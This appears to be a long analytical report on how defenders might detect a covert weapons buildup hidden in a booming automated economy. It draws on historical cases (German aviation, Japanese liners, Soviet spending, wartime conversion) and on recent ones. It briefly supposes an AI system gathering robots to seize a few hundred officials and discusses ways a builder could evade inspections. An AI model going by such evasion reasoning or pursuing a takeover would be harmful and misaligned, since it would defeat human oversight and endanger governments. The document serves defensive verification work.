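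A second check of the flagged plants would usually work better. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave nine guilty plants and about 25 innocent ones flagged. Independence is hard to arrange, though. If both checks relied on the plant's own production log, a plant could pass both by falsifying that log. An innocent plant might also fail both because its business is unusual.

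Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms, as travelers do at airports, because missing a single bomb's worth of plutonium would be so dangerous. The same reasoning applies to detecting a force that could overthrow a government. But searching a bag takes minutes, while resolving the question of the powder at Tokai took years. Inspectors can tolerate many false alarms only if the next step is quick and easy, such as comparing a plant's power bill with its declared output, and they enter only the few plants that remain suspicious.

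### Ratios and physical balances

Erratic growth in totals causes most of the difficulty with these methods. A defender can avoid some of it by checking quantities that should stay in proportion however fast the economy grows. The imaginary plant described earlier declares 50,000 delivery robots but makes 60,000. If each robot needs four motors, the plant uses 240,000 motors, 20 percent more than the 200,000 its declared output can account for. That discrepancy is the same whether the rest of the industry is shrinking or doubling every year.

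Robots are also easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. Where inspectors can count whole items, the IAEA expects the unaccounted amount to be zero and investigates any other result.

Ratios also change for innocent reasons. A new design with five motors instead of four would need 250,000 motors for 50,000 robots, slightly more than the plant with the secret surplus uses. Growth can also distort ratios. A plant that doubles its output every year and buys motors two months ahead always buys about 12 percent more than it currently uses. A full balance corrects for this by including the motors in storage, which someone has to count on site.

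Balances can reveal hidden assets, but not what assets are secretly for or who secretly controls them. The ratios worth tracking depend on what inspectors can see and what a builder can fake.

A builder could also spread the surplus across many plants. If fifty plants each made 50,000 declared robots and 200 secret ones, the surplus at each plant would be 0.4 percent of output, too small to detect from parts records with an error of 1 percent. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel when the analyst added up all fifty plants, and the combined surplus of 10,000 robots would be almost three times the expected error. But if the analyst didn't know which fifty plants had the same owner and added up a thousand instead, the same surplus would be smaller than the expected error.

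## Historical records of armament concealed in civil industry

Nobody can check a defender's estimates of a secret buildup until archives open and historians can compare them with what the builder had. The best-documented case is Germany between the world wars, which rebuilt its air force partly inside civil aviation. In the 1930s, Japan subsidized ocean liners that it could convert into aircraft carriers. The Soviet case was different because outsiders knew the country was arming, but not how much of its economy went into weapons.

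### An air force inside civil aviation

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines, heavy artillery, chemical weapons or an air force. Officers of an Inter-Allied Control Commission went to Germany to make sure that arms factories switched to civilian work.

Burns and Urquidi (1968) report in *Disarmament in Perspective* that after the First World War, Allied engineers found about twice as many arms plants as the German authorities had declared. The engineers inspected nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 to reopen. They made more than 800 inspections in six weeks of September and October 1924. But they wasted time on rumors, such as one about baby carriages that could be reassembled as machine guns. A liaison office in the German defense ministry also obstructed them, and many plants knew in advance that they were coming.

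The aircraft maker Anthony Fokker had already smuggled 120 fighters and 400 engines to the Netherlands by train. He left a few airframes behind for the inspectors to find, so they would not suspect anything was missing.

Inspectors could destroy equipment, but Germany mainly preserved skills and designs, which were easier to hide in civil aviation. The defense ministry used false job descriptions to place 120 former military pilots in the state airline Lufthansa and in "advertising squadrons". New pilots trained openly at a Commercial Flying School, founded in 1922. The school supplied pilots to Lufthansa, but some of its graduates went on to military training at Lipetsk, a secret base in the Soviet Union.

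The German army nominally discharged officers before sending them to Lipetsk, and aircraft flew there disguised as mail planes. According to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at the base over the years, and all seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes for testing. Only a minority of the residents were pilots in training, and Burns and Urquidi put the number of fighter pilots trained there by 1933 at about 120.

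Officials paid for this by asking the legislature for more money than they needed for items such as parts and labor, then diverting the excess. After 1925, the army budgeted nearly ten million marks for its flying units, and about two million of that went to Lipetsk.

The Allies permitted some of the cover. Germany argued that it should not have to do without airmail, aerial advertising and sport flying, and the Allies relaxed the limits on low-performance aircraft. In 1926, the Paris Air Agreement also let Germany build fast aircraft for air shows and speed records. Engineers then based aircraft they tested at Lipetsk on these designs. By 1927, according to *The Luftwaffe*, a history of the German air force, Germany's airlines carried more people over longer distances than those of France, Britain and Italy combined. The pilots and hangars that an observer would have noticed belonged to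 a real industry, although it depended on large subsidies.

The Heinkel He 111 shows how much of a weapon's design could be developed as a civilian product. It entered service with Lufthansa as a ten-passenger airliner, with a smoking lounge in the middle of the fuselage to leave room for a bomb bay. The aircraft was in public view, and only its military purpose was secret, as with a grocery delivery robot that has a mounting point it doesn't need for deliveries. Mass production of the bomber began soon after Hitler announced the existence of the Luftwaffe in March 1935, so the disguise covered the bomber's design but not its mass production.

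German civil aviation was still far from being an air force. *The Luftwaffe* describes the aircraft industry of January 1933 as a group of almost bankrupt firms with 4,000 workers. That summer, planners could barely get 1,000 aircraft from it for their first production program, and most of that effort went into trainers. The industry employed 16,870 workers in 1934 and 204,100 by the fall of 1938.

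The German aircraft industry doubled about once a year, the same pace that Forethought and Binder estimate for an automated economy. But the rest of the German economy grew more slowly, so foreign observers had a much steadier baseline than they would have in an industrial explosion.

### What Britain and France knew

By the usual account, foreign governments first underestimated the German air force and then overestimated it. After the Control Commission left in January 1927, Germany built airfields in areas that foreign military attachés seldom visited, and in 1932 it began keeping its officer lists secret. In November 1934, Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told Parliament that Germany's air strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe. Four months later, Hitler claimed that Germany had reached parity.

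Hitler was bluffing, and the Luftwaffe now tried to look stronger than it was. It repainted transport aircraft to resemble new bombers and flew them in mass displays, along with fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. It showed off a very fast Do 17 bomber, but the demonstration model was handmade and the production version was considerably slower. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German factories and left convinced that Germany could mass-produce superior aircraft. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain took that assessment to the Munich conference in 1938.

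While Germany exaggerated its air force, it continued to hide the cost. The public budget for 1936 was about 340 million reichsmarks, only about a tenth of the secret budget of more than three billion, which was closer to actual spending.

Purves (1966), in *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939*, finds that politicians and newspapers mostly overestimated German air strength even before Hitler's announcement. The British Air Ministry thought about 250 German civil aircraft could be used for war, while newspapers owned by Viscount Rothermere put the number at roughly 2,400. French officials believed German factories could soon make 2,500 aircraft a month on a war footing. Actual output averaged 164 a month in 1934 and had only just reached 700 when war broke out in 1939.

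The Air Ministry's estimate was much closer. In late 1934, it expected Germany to have about 500 front-line aircraft a year later. At the end of 1935, Germany had 565 suitable aircraft, although many lacked engines or other parts. Purves attributes the difference between the estimates to the amateurs counting everything that might become an air force, including airliners, sport-flying clubs and factory space, while the ministry counted aircraft organized into squadrons.

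A defender in an automated economy would face the same choice in deciding which robots to count. Counting only robots already organized for combat could miss a force that needs just one software update to fight, but counting every robot that could fight would make almost any industrial country look like a military threat. The British argument over convertible aircraft faded by early 1935, partly because new military aircraft no longer looked much like civil ones. Civilian and military robots might not diverge in this way.

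French officials made a similar mistake about soldiers. In February 1934, Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 militarily trained men, a figure that included Nazi paramilitary groups. The German army itself had between 170,000 and 215,000 men that April. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, the French did not realize how much stronger their own forces were. An inflated estimate may have discouraged them from acting while it was still fairly safe.

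The British and French governments both had evidence that Germany was rearming. In June 1933, an official of the German Air Ministry told the British air attaché that it was useless to try to keep air rearmament secret. When the attaché pointed to two new mail planes, another official's wife said she supposed they were the new single-seat fighters. The French General Staff noticed that the wartime aircraft factories were working again and that imports of raw materials for war had risen enormously.

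In August 1933, France sent Britain a dossier on German violations and asked for comments. Burns and Urquidi describe how the British Foreign Office avoided answering for months, although the War Office agreed with 90 percent of the evidence. Ministers feared that an accusation would wreck the disarmament talks in Geneva. The foreign secretary also argued that Britain could not use its information to support public charges because it came from secret sources. In January 1934, Britain warned France that taking the case to the League of Nations would bring the two countries into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped it.

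An earlier warning came in December 1926, when the Manchester Guardian exposed German military work in the Soviet Union. The German government fell, but the work at Lipetsk expanded. The Control Commission, which left Germany in January 1927, stated in its final report that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

By then there was hardly anyone to enforce the treaty. Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, traces how cooperation among the victors broke down. The US Senate rejected the treaty, Britain and France failed to agree on an alliance, and British planners prepared for a possible war with France. Many British officials also thought the treaty unfair. If defenders could still have stopped Germany in March 1936, the French dossier gave them more than two and a half years of warning.

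Historians disagree about how much the secret work achieved. According to Burns and Urquidi, the violations before 1933 did not add significantly to Germany's military strength. In 1931, the army had 70 aircraft and ten working tanks, and in March 1933 it had enough ammunition for only 14 days of war with Poland. *Sowing the Wind* argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technology developed in the Soviet Union. Both could be right. A few prototypes and instructors add little to an army's strength but can save years when it expands, so anyone who counted only weapons in 1931 would have seen little danger.

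Civil aviation helped hide the military purpose of Germany's pilots and aircraft designs. But there was no general boom to hide the expansion that followed, since the Depression had sharply reduced German exports and left the country short of foreign currency. This made the surge in raw material imports a useful sign of rearmament. The same surge would have been much weaker evidence in a country where every factory was expanding. The German case therefore shows that a civil industry can hide preparations for a buildup, but it provides little evidence about whether a boom can hide the buildup itself.

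### Japan's convertible liners

In 1934, McClintock, a US vice consul in the port of Kobe, reported in *The Strategical Value of Japan’s New Merchant Fleet* that Japan's navy was offering shipowners an extra five yen per ton for "special provisions", which included high speed, long range, large tanks and mountings for guns. McClintock went aboard some of the new freighters and saw where the guns would go. The ships traded with America, so a foreman on an American dock could have checked for the mountings too.

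However, the extra features did not prove that Japan planned a war, since subsidized American ships also had places for guns. One Japanese company, Mitsui, appears to have refused the navy's money to avoid being obligated to the navy. Its new freighters still met all the navy's requirements except the gun mountings, because speed and large tanks were also good for business.

These freighters would have served the navy as transports and supply ships. Two larger liners, the Kashiwara Maru and the Izumo Maru, were meant from the start to be convertible into aircraft carriers. The navy paid 60 percent of their cost, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. According to another article on the site, they had a stronger main deck and more height between decks than a normal merchant ship. A visitor on the quay probably would not have noticed these features, though a shipyard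 worker might have.

Work on the two liners began in March and November 1939. The navy took them over in February 1941, before either had been launched, according to History of War's *Junyo (or Hiyo) class aircraft carriers*. They never carried passengers, so no foreign dockworker could see inside them. The table compares them with two other converted liners.

| Liner and carrier name | Condition when the navy took over | Takeover | In service as a carrier | Time taken |
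|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwara Maru (Jun'yō) | Under construction | February 1941 | May 1942 | 15 months |
| Izumo Maru (Hiyō) | Under construction | February 1941 | July 1942 | Almost 18 months |
| Kasuga Maru (Taiyō) | Launched but unfinished | 1941 | September 1941 | About 8 months at most |
| Argentina Maru (Kaiyō) | Completed in 1939 | December 1942 | November 1943 | Over 11 months |

*Weapons and Warfare* gives eight months for the conversion of the two largest ships, which does not fit their dates unless it leaves out part of the work. They joined the fleet about five and eight months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A defender who discovered the plan when the navy took over the ships would have had more than a year to respond, but the hulls already existed at that point. Wartime conversions of car plants also raise the question of how much work a builder can do in advance.

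A liner did not need a special design to become a carrier. Japan also converted the German liner Scharnhorst, which was stranded there when war broke out in Europe, although Japan had played no part in building it. Inspectors who looked only for unusually strong decks would have missed the ship's potential as a carrier. It could operate only 27 aircraft, compared with about 50 on each of the two largest conversions.

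It is unclear whether the liners were meant to evade a treaty. One of the *Weapons and Warfare* articles says the program was a way around limits on carriers. The other says planning began only after Japan had withdrawn from the naval treaties in 1935, in which case the ships broke no agreement. Either way, the navy got a reserve of carriers without paying their full cost in peacetime.

Japan hid the purpose of its liners better than Germany hid its air force, because it needed only a few ships and the shipping lines had real routes for them. Growth in the merchant fleet made new liners unremarkable, though a single liner would have been just as plausible without that growth. In the case of the freighters, at least, foreign officials saw the military features but were not alarmed enough to demand that Japan stop.

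### The military share of the Soviet economy

Few outsiders believed the Soviet Union's published figure for defense spending, which as late as 1988 was a single line of 21 billion rubles in the state budget. Walsh writes that the true figure was hard to find because of secrecy, uncertainty about the ruble's value and the spread of military work across many ministries.

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated Soviet military spending by counting troops, ships, aircraft, missiles and other items, multiplying each count by a price and adding up the results. Analysts used two sets of prices, one in dollars and one in rubles. The dollar total was an estimate of what it would cost the United States to field the same forces, which was a measure of their size. The ruble total could be divided by the Soviet Union's total output to give the burden on its economy, as the CIA explained in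 the 1980s.

Suppose the Soviet army had 1,000 tanks that would each cost $500,000 to build in America, for a total dollar cost of $500 million. If analysts thought that a tank cost 200,000 rubles in the Soviet Union and later learned that it cost 400,000, they would have to double their estimate of the tanks' burden on the Soviet economy. The dollar cost and the number of tanks would stay the same.

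In 1976, the CIA raised its estimate of defense's share of Soviet output from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. The main reason it gave was that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles than it had assumed. This meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than analysts had believed, and that the country was giving up more to maintain the same forces.

The dollar figures support this explanation. Before the revision, the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* estimated that Soviet defense programs cost about $93 billion in 1974, in 1973 prices, 20 percent more than American spending. Afterward, the CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* estimated about $120 billion for 1976, in 1975 prices, roughly a third more than American spending. Inflation alone would raise the earlier figure to about $111 billion, and two years of moderate growth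 could explain most of the remaining difference. If the CIA had missed half the Soviet forces, the dollar estimate should have doubled too.

Critics doubted that ruble prices were the whole explanation. The CIA had earlier estimated that weapons and construction made up about 20 percent of Soviet defense spending in 1972, but now it said about 40 percent. If the estimated total had also doubled, the estimated cost of weapons and construction must have risen fourfold, which is a very large error to attribute to prices. The critics may have been right that the CIA had also misjudged how many weapons the factories were making, but the dollar figures make a large hidden force unlikely.

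American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos and shipyards, but they could not show what was inside a factory or what its products cost. Counting weapons from these photographs worked best for large ones that were easy to recognize. If Soviet forces had consisted of machines that looked like civilian delivery robots, analysts would not have known which ones to count.

Prices would also be harder to estimate in an automated economy. If robots got cheaper every few months, an analyst using last year's prices would overstate the burden of a robot army. Even in the slow-growing Soviet economy, the revision changed the estimated military burden by about five percentage points of output. The hypothetical force that could seize power would cost 1 percent of output, about a fifth of that error.

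Secrecy and artificial prices hid the cost of the Soviet buildup. Civilian growth did not hide the buildup itself, and no one mistook Soviet missiles for civilian goods. The Soviet case is mostly a warning against using the military's share of a country's output to detect a buildup, because estimates of that share can be badly wrong even when the count of weapons is about right.

### Buildups that left no record

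Historians can study only the buildups they know about. Suppose ten governments hid weapons in civil industry, foreign observers caught four of them, and no evidence of the other six survived. Historians would then know of only the four that were caught, and could wrongly conclude that observers always catch such buildups.

The German case is less misleading because archives show both what observers noticed and what they missed, but the archives have gaps. Burns and Urquidi doubt that anyone will ever find complete statistics on the German violations. Two later reconstructions of the army's size in the fall of 1934 differ by 50,000 men.

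A large force that goes to war is eventually discovered, so the cases missing from the historical record are probably small forces, abandoned programs and weapons for coups that never took place. We would also learn the most from these cases about a faction or an AI system that needed only enough machines to capture a few hundred officials. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union were states, with their own territory and the power to keep most foreigners out.

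False alarms are missing from the record too. The rumor about the baby carriages survived, but inspectors must have followed many other leads that came to nothing and nobody thought worth writing down. Without records of those leads, historians cannot work out how often a suspicious factory in the 1920s was really making weapons.

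## Evidence on how fast civilian factories convert to weapons

The Japanese navy took 15 to 18 months to turn two unfinished liners into aircraft carriers, although it had planned for the change from the start. Factories also have a *conversion time*, which runs from the decision to switch a civilian plant to weapons until the plant produces them in useful quantities. A plant that can convert between two inspections gives defenders almost no warning.

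The United States openly converted much of its industry during the Second World War and kept detailed records. The government paid many of the bills, stopped production of competing civilian goods and made companies share their methods. Anyone building weapons in secret with the same machines would have had none of this help and would probably have taken longer.

### The steps of a conversion

A factory converting to weapons needs a design it can make, suitable tools, materials, trained workers and a way to test the product. Then it has to increase output from the first few units to a steady rate. Some of these steps overlap. For example, American carmakers built many parts of their first tanks in their tool rooms while they rearranged the machines on the factory floor.

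*Converting Industry* (1942) is the War Production Board's transcript of a conference for trade-magazine editors on February 13, 1942, the same month that American carmakers stopped making civilian cars. Officials from the board, which directed American war production, described many successful conversions. A maker of orange squeezers had switched to gauges, a maker of hair curlers to aircraft clamps, and a silk-stocking firm to fittings for wing hinges. But small firms like these mostly made parts. A tank had more than 30,000 parts, and hundreds of plants might supply one assembly line.

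Redesigning a weapon part could sometimes let a factory make it with the tools it already had. One manufacturer, which pressed a million handbag frames a week, wanted to make a loading device for a rapid-fire gun. The existing device was a casting, and the firm had no machines to mill or grind it. The owner redesigned it in pressed steel at half the weight, and it worked when the army tested it.

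Most firms could not avoid the problem. Philip Reed, who ran the board's industry branches, said that civilian tools were generally unsuited to war work and that other buyers had already claimed the new ones. His staff therefore had to combine tools from several companies to make a working set. Locomotive builders were used to the fine tolerances (permitted errors in size) that tanks required but not to mass production, while carmakers mass-produced to much looser tolerances.

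*Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The aircraft engine's connecting rod, which joins a piston to the crankshaft, took 93 operations to make, against 25 for the car's. The crankshaft took 80 operations instead of 62, and the cylinder block had 17 pieces instead of one. If every operation took equally long, a shop that could make 1,000 Cadillac rods a day could make only about 270 Allison rods, even if all its machines were precise enough.

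Workers also had to learn new skills. Welders from car-body plants needed three to six weeks to qualify for work on stainless steel exhaust parts. Companies that had started early were overwhelmed by visitors from other firms, and some of these companies asked whether they were supposed to train people or produce weapons.

Even a plant with the right tools and workers was slow at first. The time needed to make an Oerlikon antiaircraft gun fell from 132 hours to 35 (cited in Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war plants in early 1943 were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian plants had been in 1939 (described in Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*). His estimate relied on many conjectures, but shipyard records also show that output per worker fell at first and rose steadily only from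 late 1942.

A plant being converted could sit idle between ending its old product and starting the new one, and idle workers and missing deliveries would be easy to notice. But Reed suggested filling the gap by making civilian goods from materials in stock, to keep the workforce together. Anyone hiding a buildup could do the same, and the plant's customers might notice nothing until it switched to weapons.

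Many conversions were also partial. A firm might use its machines for a few extra hours to fill another company's war order. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, had no figures for how far conversion had gone and thought "there has been a lot done that we don't know about." If the agency in charge did not know, a foreign intelligence service would have had even more trouble finding out.

### From the first orders to full output

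Gropman reports that Chrysler received its first tank blueprints and order nine months after the invasion of Poland, or around June 1940. The United States made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943.

Munitions output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943, in the constant-price figures Landon-Lane and Rockoff use. Their statistical tests show growth speeding up in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor, and slowing in late 1943 or early 1944. Full output therefore came more than three years after Chrysler's order and about two years after the United States entered the war.

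Many historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the War Production Board rationed steel, copper and aluminum, for the rise in American munitions output during World War II. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, because monthly output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They suggest that output may have started slowly simply because building things took time, and that much of the coordination came from firms pursuing profit.

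If they are right, AI-written production plans may not convert factories within weeks. But the comparison is imperfect, because the wartime plan divided metal among government agencies and their contractors, while an AI system could plan every cut on every machine.

The wartime office that allocated certain aluminum parts to aircraft makers appears to have overstated its needs for about two quarters to get a larger share. Someone secretly building weapons could exaggerate in the same way to get extra metal, and in a boom many firms that weren't building weapons would exaggerate too.

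Gropman argues that American industry mobilized for World War II less efficiently than it could have, and rejects the legend that it performed a miracle. The country had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans to protect its factories from bombing. Industrial output rose 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, only a little more than the 38 percent it rose in peacetime from 1921 to 1924. Weapons output grew much faster because existing factories switched products and the government paid for new ones.

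Between 1941 and 1944, munitions output grew sevenfold, but total industrial output grew much as it had in the early 1920s, so an observer who tracked only the total could have missed the buildup. The change in what factories made was still easy to notice, because American showrooms had no new cars. An automated economy that doubled every year might be able to make both the weapons and the cars. This should worry defenders, because a shortage of consumer goods would then no longer reveal a buildup.

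### Converted plants and new ones

Conversion was easiest when the product hardly changed. Production of most kinds of munitions suddenly sped up after Pearl Harbor, but production of combat and motor vehicles did not. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest this was partly because the army could take trucks directly from civilian production lines.

Other weapons needed new buildings. Gropman writes that conversion alone could not have produced all the munitions the country needed. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942. Floor space for aircraft production grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. Officials at the War Production Board's conference said that final assembly of an aircraft took 500,000 to 2 million square feet. Makers of stoves and refrigerators could supply tail surfaces and propellers,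 but few of them had a building large enough to assemble a bomber.

Ford's plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, was the most famous of the new plants. In early 1941, Ford agreed to make parts for the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft, and it later agreed to build complete aircraft. Construction of the plant began in April 1941. Ford's engineers had to redraw many of Consolidated's plans, which were not precise enough for mass production. They also made hard steel dies, which stamp out identical parts quickly but are expensive to alter, and the air force kept changing the bomber's design. The plant had trouble keeping workers because there was too little housing nearby.

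The Willow Run plant completed its first bomber in September 1942, 17 months after ground-breaking, and had finished fewer than 60 by the end of the year. Output climbed through 1943 and passed 400 a month in the spring of 1944, roughly one bomber per working hour. About half of the three years between ground-breaking and full output came after the first bomber. A defender worried about a fleet of thousands would have had that extra time to respond. If a few dozen aircraft were enough for the builder's purpose, the defender would have had much less time.

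In 1936, Britain's Air Ministry began paying for "shadow factories", new plants that carmakers such as Austin and Rover managed alongside their own. Despite the name, the government announced the program publicly. One of the later plants, at Castle Bromwich near Birmingham, was meant to mass-produce Spitfire fighters under the carmaker Lord Nuffield. Construction began in the summer of 1938, but by May 1940 the plant had delivered no finished Spitfires. The government then handed it to Vickers, whose subsidiary had designed the aircraft, and the plant delivered its first ten in June. It eventually built about 12,000, more than half of all Spitfires.

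Carmakers ran both plants, and both took well over a year to finish their first aircraft. The carmakers' experience with mass production clearly helped, but they also needed to know how to build aircraft. A builder whose AI systems already had both kinds of knowledge could avoid some of the delay, but would still have to construct a very large factory.

### Volkswagen's plant at Osnabrück

On September 7, 2026, investors and officials agreed on the outline of a deal to convert a Volkswagen car plant in Osnabrück, Germany, to defense work. Amann and Steitz report in *Volkswagen finds defence future for German plant amid major overhaul* that the buyers would be the state of Lower Saxony and Aurelius Capital, an Israeli investment company. The deal could preserve about 1,400 of the plant's 1,800 jobs. The plant's first project would be to work with Rafael, an Israeli arms company, on parts for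 air defense systems.

The schedule is uncertain. Volkswagen Group's *Setting the course for the future of the Osnabrück site* says the company decided in 2024 to end vehicle production at the site in summer 2027. It says a timetable for the new work will come later, and the sale still needs final agreements and approvals. Globes' *VW in talks with Rafael to produce Iron Dome* cites an earlier Financial Times report that production could begin within 12 to 18 months. According to The Jerusalem Post, that estimate assumed the workers would agree to the switch. If the period is counted from the September agreement, production would begin between September 2027 and March 2028.

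The estimate is fairly short because the plant would make the heavy trucks, launchers and generators for Rafael's Iron Dome system but not the missiles, which Rafael plans to handle at a separate, specialized site. An unnamed source in United24 Media's *Volkswagen to Shift From Cars to Missile Defense* calls the transition "quite easy" and says it would need little new investment. As in the United States in 1942, vehicles are the easy part to convert. Amann and Steitz also describe a possible project to turn Volkswagen's Amarok pickup trucks into military vehicles.

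Negotiating a conversion may take longer than the engineering. Volkswagen's managers, the works council, the union, the state government and the investors all had to take part, and employee representatives had spent two years seeking a future for the plant. Newspapers reported the plan months before the agreement, so a foreign government could have learned of it without spies. The sole owner of an automated plant with no employees could avoid these negotiations and the publicity.

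Volkswagen is looking for new uses for its plants because too few people are buying its cars. trend's *VW-Werk wird Rüstungsstandort* (2026) names four more German sites, including an Audi plant, with no successor models planned from the early 2030s. The United States also had spare capacity when it began converting factories to weapons production, with five million people still unemployed at the end of 1941. In an AI boom, however, robot factories would probably be busy with civilian orders. An owner who converted one would have to turn away customers or build extra capacity in advance, and a defender might notice either.

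Some carmakers are moving into weapons that need less space than a bomber. The Jerusalem Post reports that in January Renault announced plans to make drones for Ukraine and France, under a ten-year contract worth about $1.2 billion. Small drones need even less room, and Ukrainian workshops assemble them in ordinary buildings. Observers could no longer detect a buildup of such weapons by looking for huge assembly halls like those of the 1940s.

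### Artillery shells since 2022

The rush to make artillery shells after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a more recent test of how fast weapons production can grow. Most of the shell makers already made munitions, so this was mainly an expansion of existing production, with little conversion of civilian plants. They missed their targets even though they already knew much of what a carmaker would have had to learn.

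In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine one million artillery rounds within twelve months. They delivered about half on time and reached the million near the end of 2024. Some of the rounds came from existing stocks, so factories made only part of the total. The United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimeter shells a month before Russia's invasion. It aimed to make 100,000 a month by the fall of 2025, but was making about 40,000 by the middle of that year.

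Money and politics explain part of the delay. Companies hesitated to build plants without long-term contracts, and no government halted civilian production to free up machines. Once it had a firm plan, the German arms company Rheinmetall opened a new shell factory at Unterlüß in August 2025, 18 months after breaking ground. Willow Run had taken almost the same time to produce its first bomber. Rheinmetall did not plan to reach full output of up to 350,000 shells a year until 2027.

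Explosives were a harder obstacle to overcome. A car-parts maker can learn to forge and machine a steel shell body, but filling it takes explosives from specialized chemical plants. The United States had stopped making TNT in the 1980s. In November 2024, the army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky, which was expected to take about four years.

American planners had faced a similar shortage in 1940. According to Gropman, the government paid for 85 percent of the wartime construction of military explosives plants because there was little civilian industry to convert. These plants were also hard to hide. Landon-Lane and Rockoff quote an account of a DuPont gunpowder project in southern Indiana, where job seekers increased a town's population from 800 to 15,000. A chemical plant staffed by robots would not need housing for workers, but it would still need storage tanks and wide safety distances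 between its buildings.

Explosives matter more for a large force than for a small one. A 155-millimeter shell holds roughly 10 kilograms of explosive, so the American target of 100,000 shells a month would require about 1,000 metric tons a month. Arming 10,000 drones with 1 kilogram each would require 10 tons in total. Tracking explosives could give defenders good warning of preparations for a long war between armies, but much less warning of a coup by a small force, and none if its robots carried no explosives.

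### What robots and software could shorten

Flexible factories have greatly shortened some production delays. Around 1970, the engineer Shigeo Shingo helped Toyota cut the time needed to change the dies on a 1,000-ton press from four hours to three minutes, mainly by having workers prepare the next die while the press was still running. But Toyota had already designed, made and tested that die. These times measure changeover, a switch between products that workers already know how to make, whereas conversion also includes learning to make the new product.

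In the 1980s, Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared 35 American flexible manufacturing systems, groups of computer-controlled machines that can make different parts, with 60 Japanese ones. The Japanese systems made 93 different parts on average and added 22 new ones a year, while the American systems made ten and added one. The machines were similar, and Jaikumar attributed the difference mostly to the engineers who programmed and ran them. This supports the idea that better software could speed up conversion, since AI might do much of that engineering. But the systems made metal parts, and a complete weapon also needs assembly, electronics and testing.

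General-purpose robots could help most by reducing the need to train workers. A human welder needs weeks to qualify for a new metal, but once one robot can do the job reliably, its software can be copied to thousands of others the same day. With such robots, the companies that were swamped with trainees in 1942 could have distributed software instead of training each worker. Some of the ramp-up could also be faster, because an improvement at one plant would reach all the others immediately.

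Software can design a die in minutes, but cutting it from hardened steel takes longer, and a part that takes 93 operations needs a lot of machine time however good the plan is. Robots that can use many tools would avoid some of this work, but they might be slower than specialized machines, so a quickly converted plant could have low output.

Simulation can reduce the number of tests a weapon needs, but someone eventually has to fire it. A builder in a hurry might accept more failures than an army would. Tests can also reveal a secret project, because explosions and swarms of drones are hard to disguise as civilian activity.

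The table shows how these changes might add up for a simple weapon. The numbers, in months, are invented, and each step starts when the one above it ends.

| Step | Present methods | With AI planning | With AI planning and general-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and production plans | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Training workers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Testing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp-up to a steady rate | 8 | 4 | 2 |
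| Total | 24 | 17 | 8 |

In this example, AI planning alone cuts the time by less than a third because it doesn't shorten the longest physical step. Robots save more time. But if the weapon also needed a new explosives plant that took 48 months to build, useful output would take at least 48 months in all three cases.

A patient builder could also do most of the work before the visible conversion begins. It could design the weapon, test a few copies, store the tools and stockpile the explosives while the plant kept serving its customers. The remaining work would be closer to one of Toyota's changeovers than to Willow Run. Defenders could then infer little from the long conversion times of the 1940s about how soon the plant could produce weapons, unless they had found the stored tools or noticed the tests. A plant that openly makes weapons alongside civilian goods has even less to do, since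 its tools and trained staff are already in use.

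## Observation of China's commercial shipyards

Several of China's largest shipyards build warships and merchant ships in the same docks, with the same steel. They are probably the most closely watched dual-use factories in the world. Commercial satellites photograph them, trade databases list the merchant ships they deliver, and most of their customers are foreign. Their current boom has little to do with AI, but it includes a military buildup.

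Funaiole (2026) told a US House committee in *Charting a New Course* that China's share of world shipbuilding grew from less than 5 percent in 2000 to more than 53 percent in 2025. 中金在线's *船舶行业：国内造船三大指标份额全球领先 驶入“绿色+智能”新航道* (2026) gives the Chinese industry association's figure for the first nine months of 2026 as 63.6 percent. That figure uses deadweight tonnage, the weight a ship can carry, which counts big tankers and bulk carriers more heavily, so the two shares may not be strictly comparable. Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) reports that Chinese output in those nine months rose 50.7 percent from a year earlier and that Chinese yards won 81.8 percent of the world's new orders. Zou (2026) reports in *China Dominates as Global Shipbuilding Orderbook Hits Record* that some yards have orders stretching toward 2030.

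An earlier boom, from 2000 to 2010, was even faster. *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 46 active Chinese yards in 2000 and 296 in 2010. Annual output grew about 38-fold in that decade, doubling roughly every two years. The navy's growth came mostly afterward, with about 70 percent of its present warships launched after 2010, according to CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*. An analyst who concluded in 2008 that a new dock was for merchant ships would usually have been right, but a few years later the navy might have been using it too.

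### The estimate of 232 to 1

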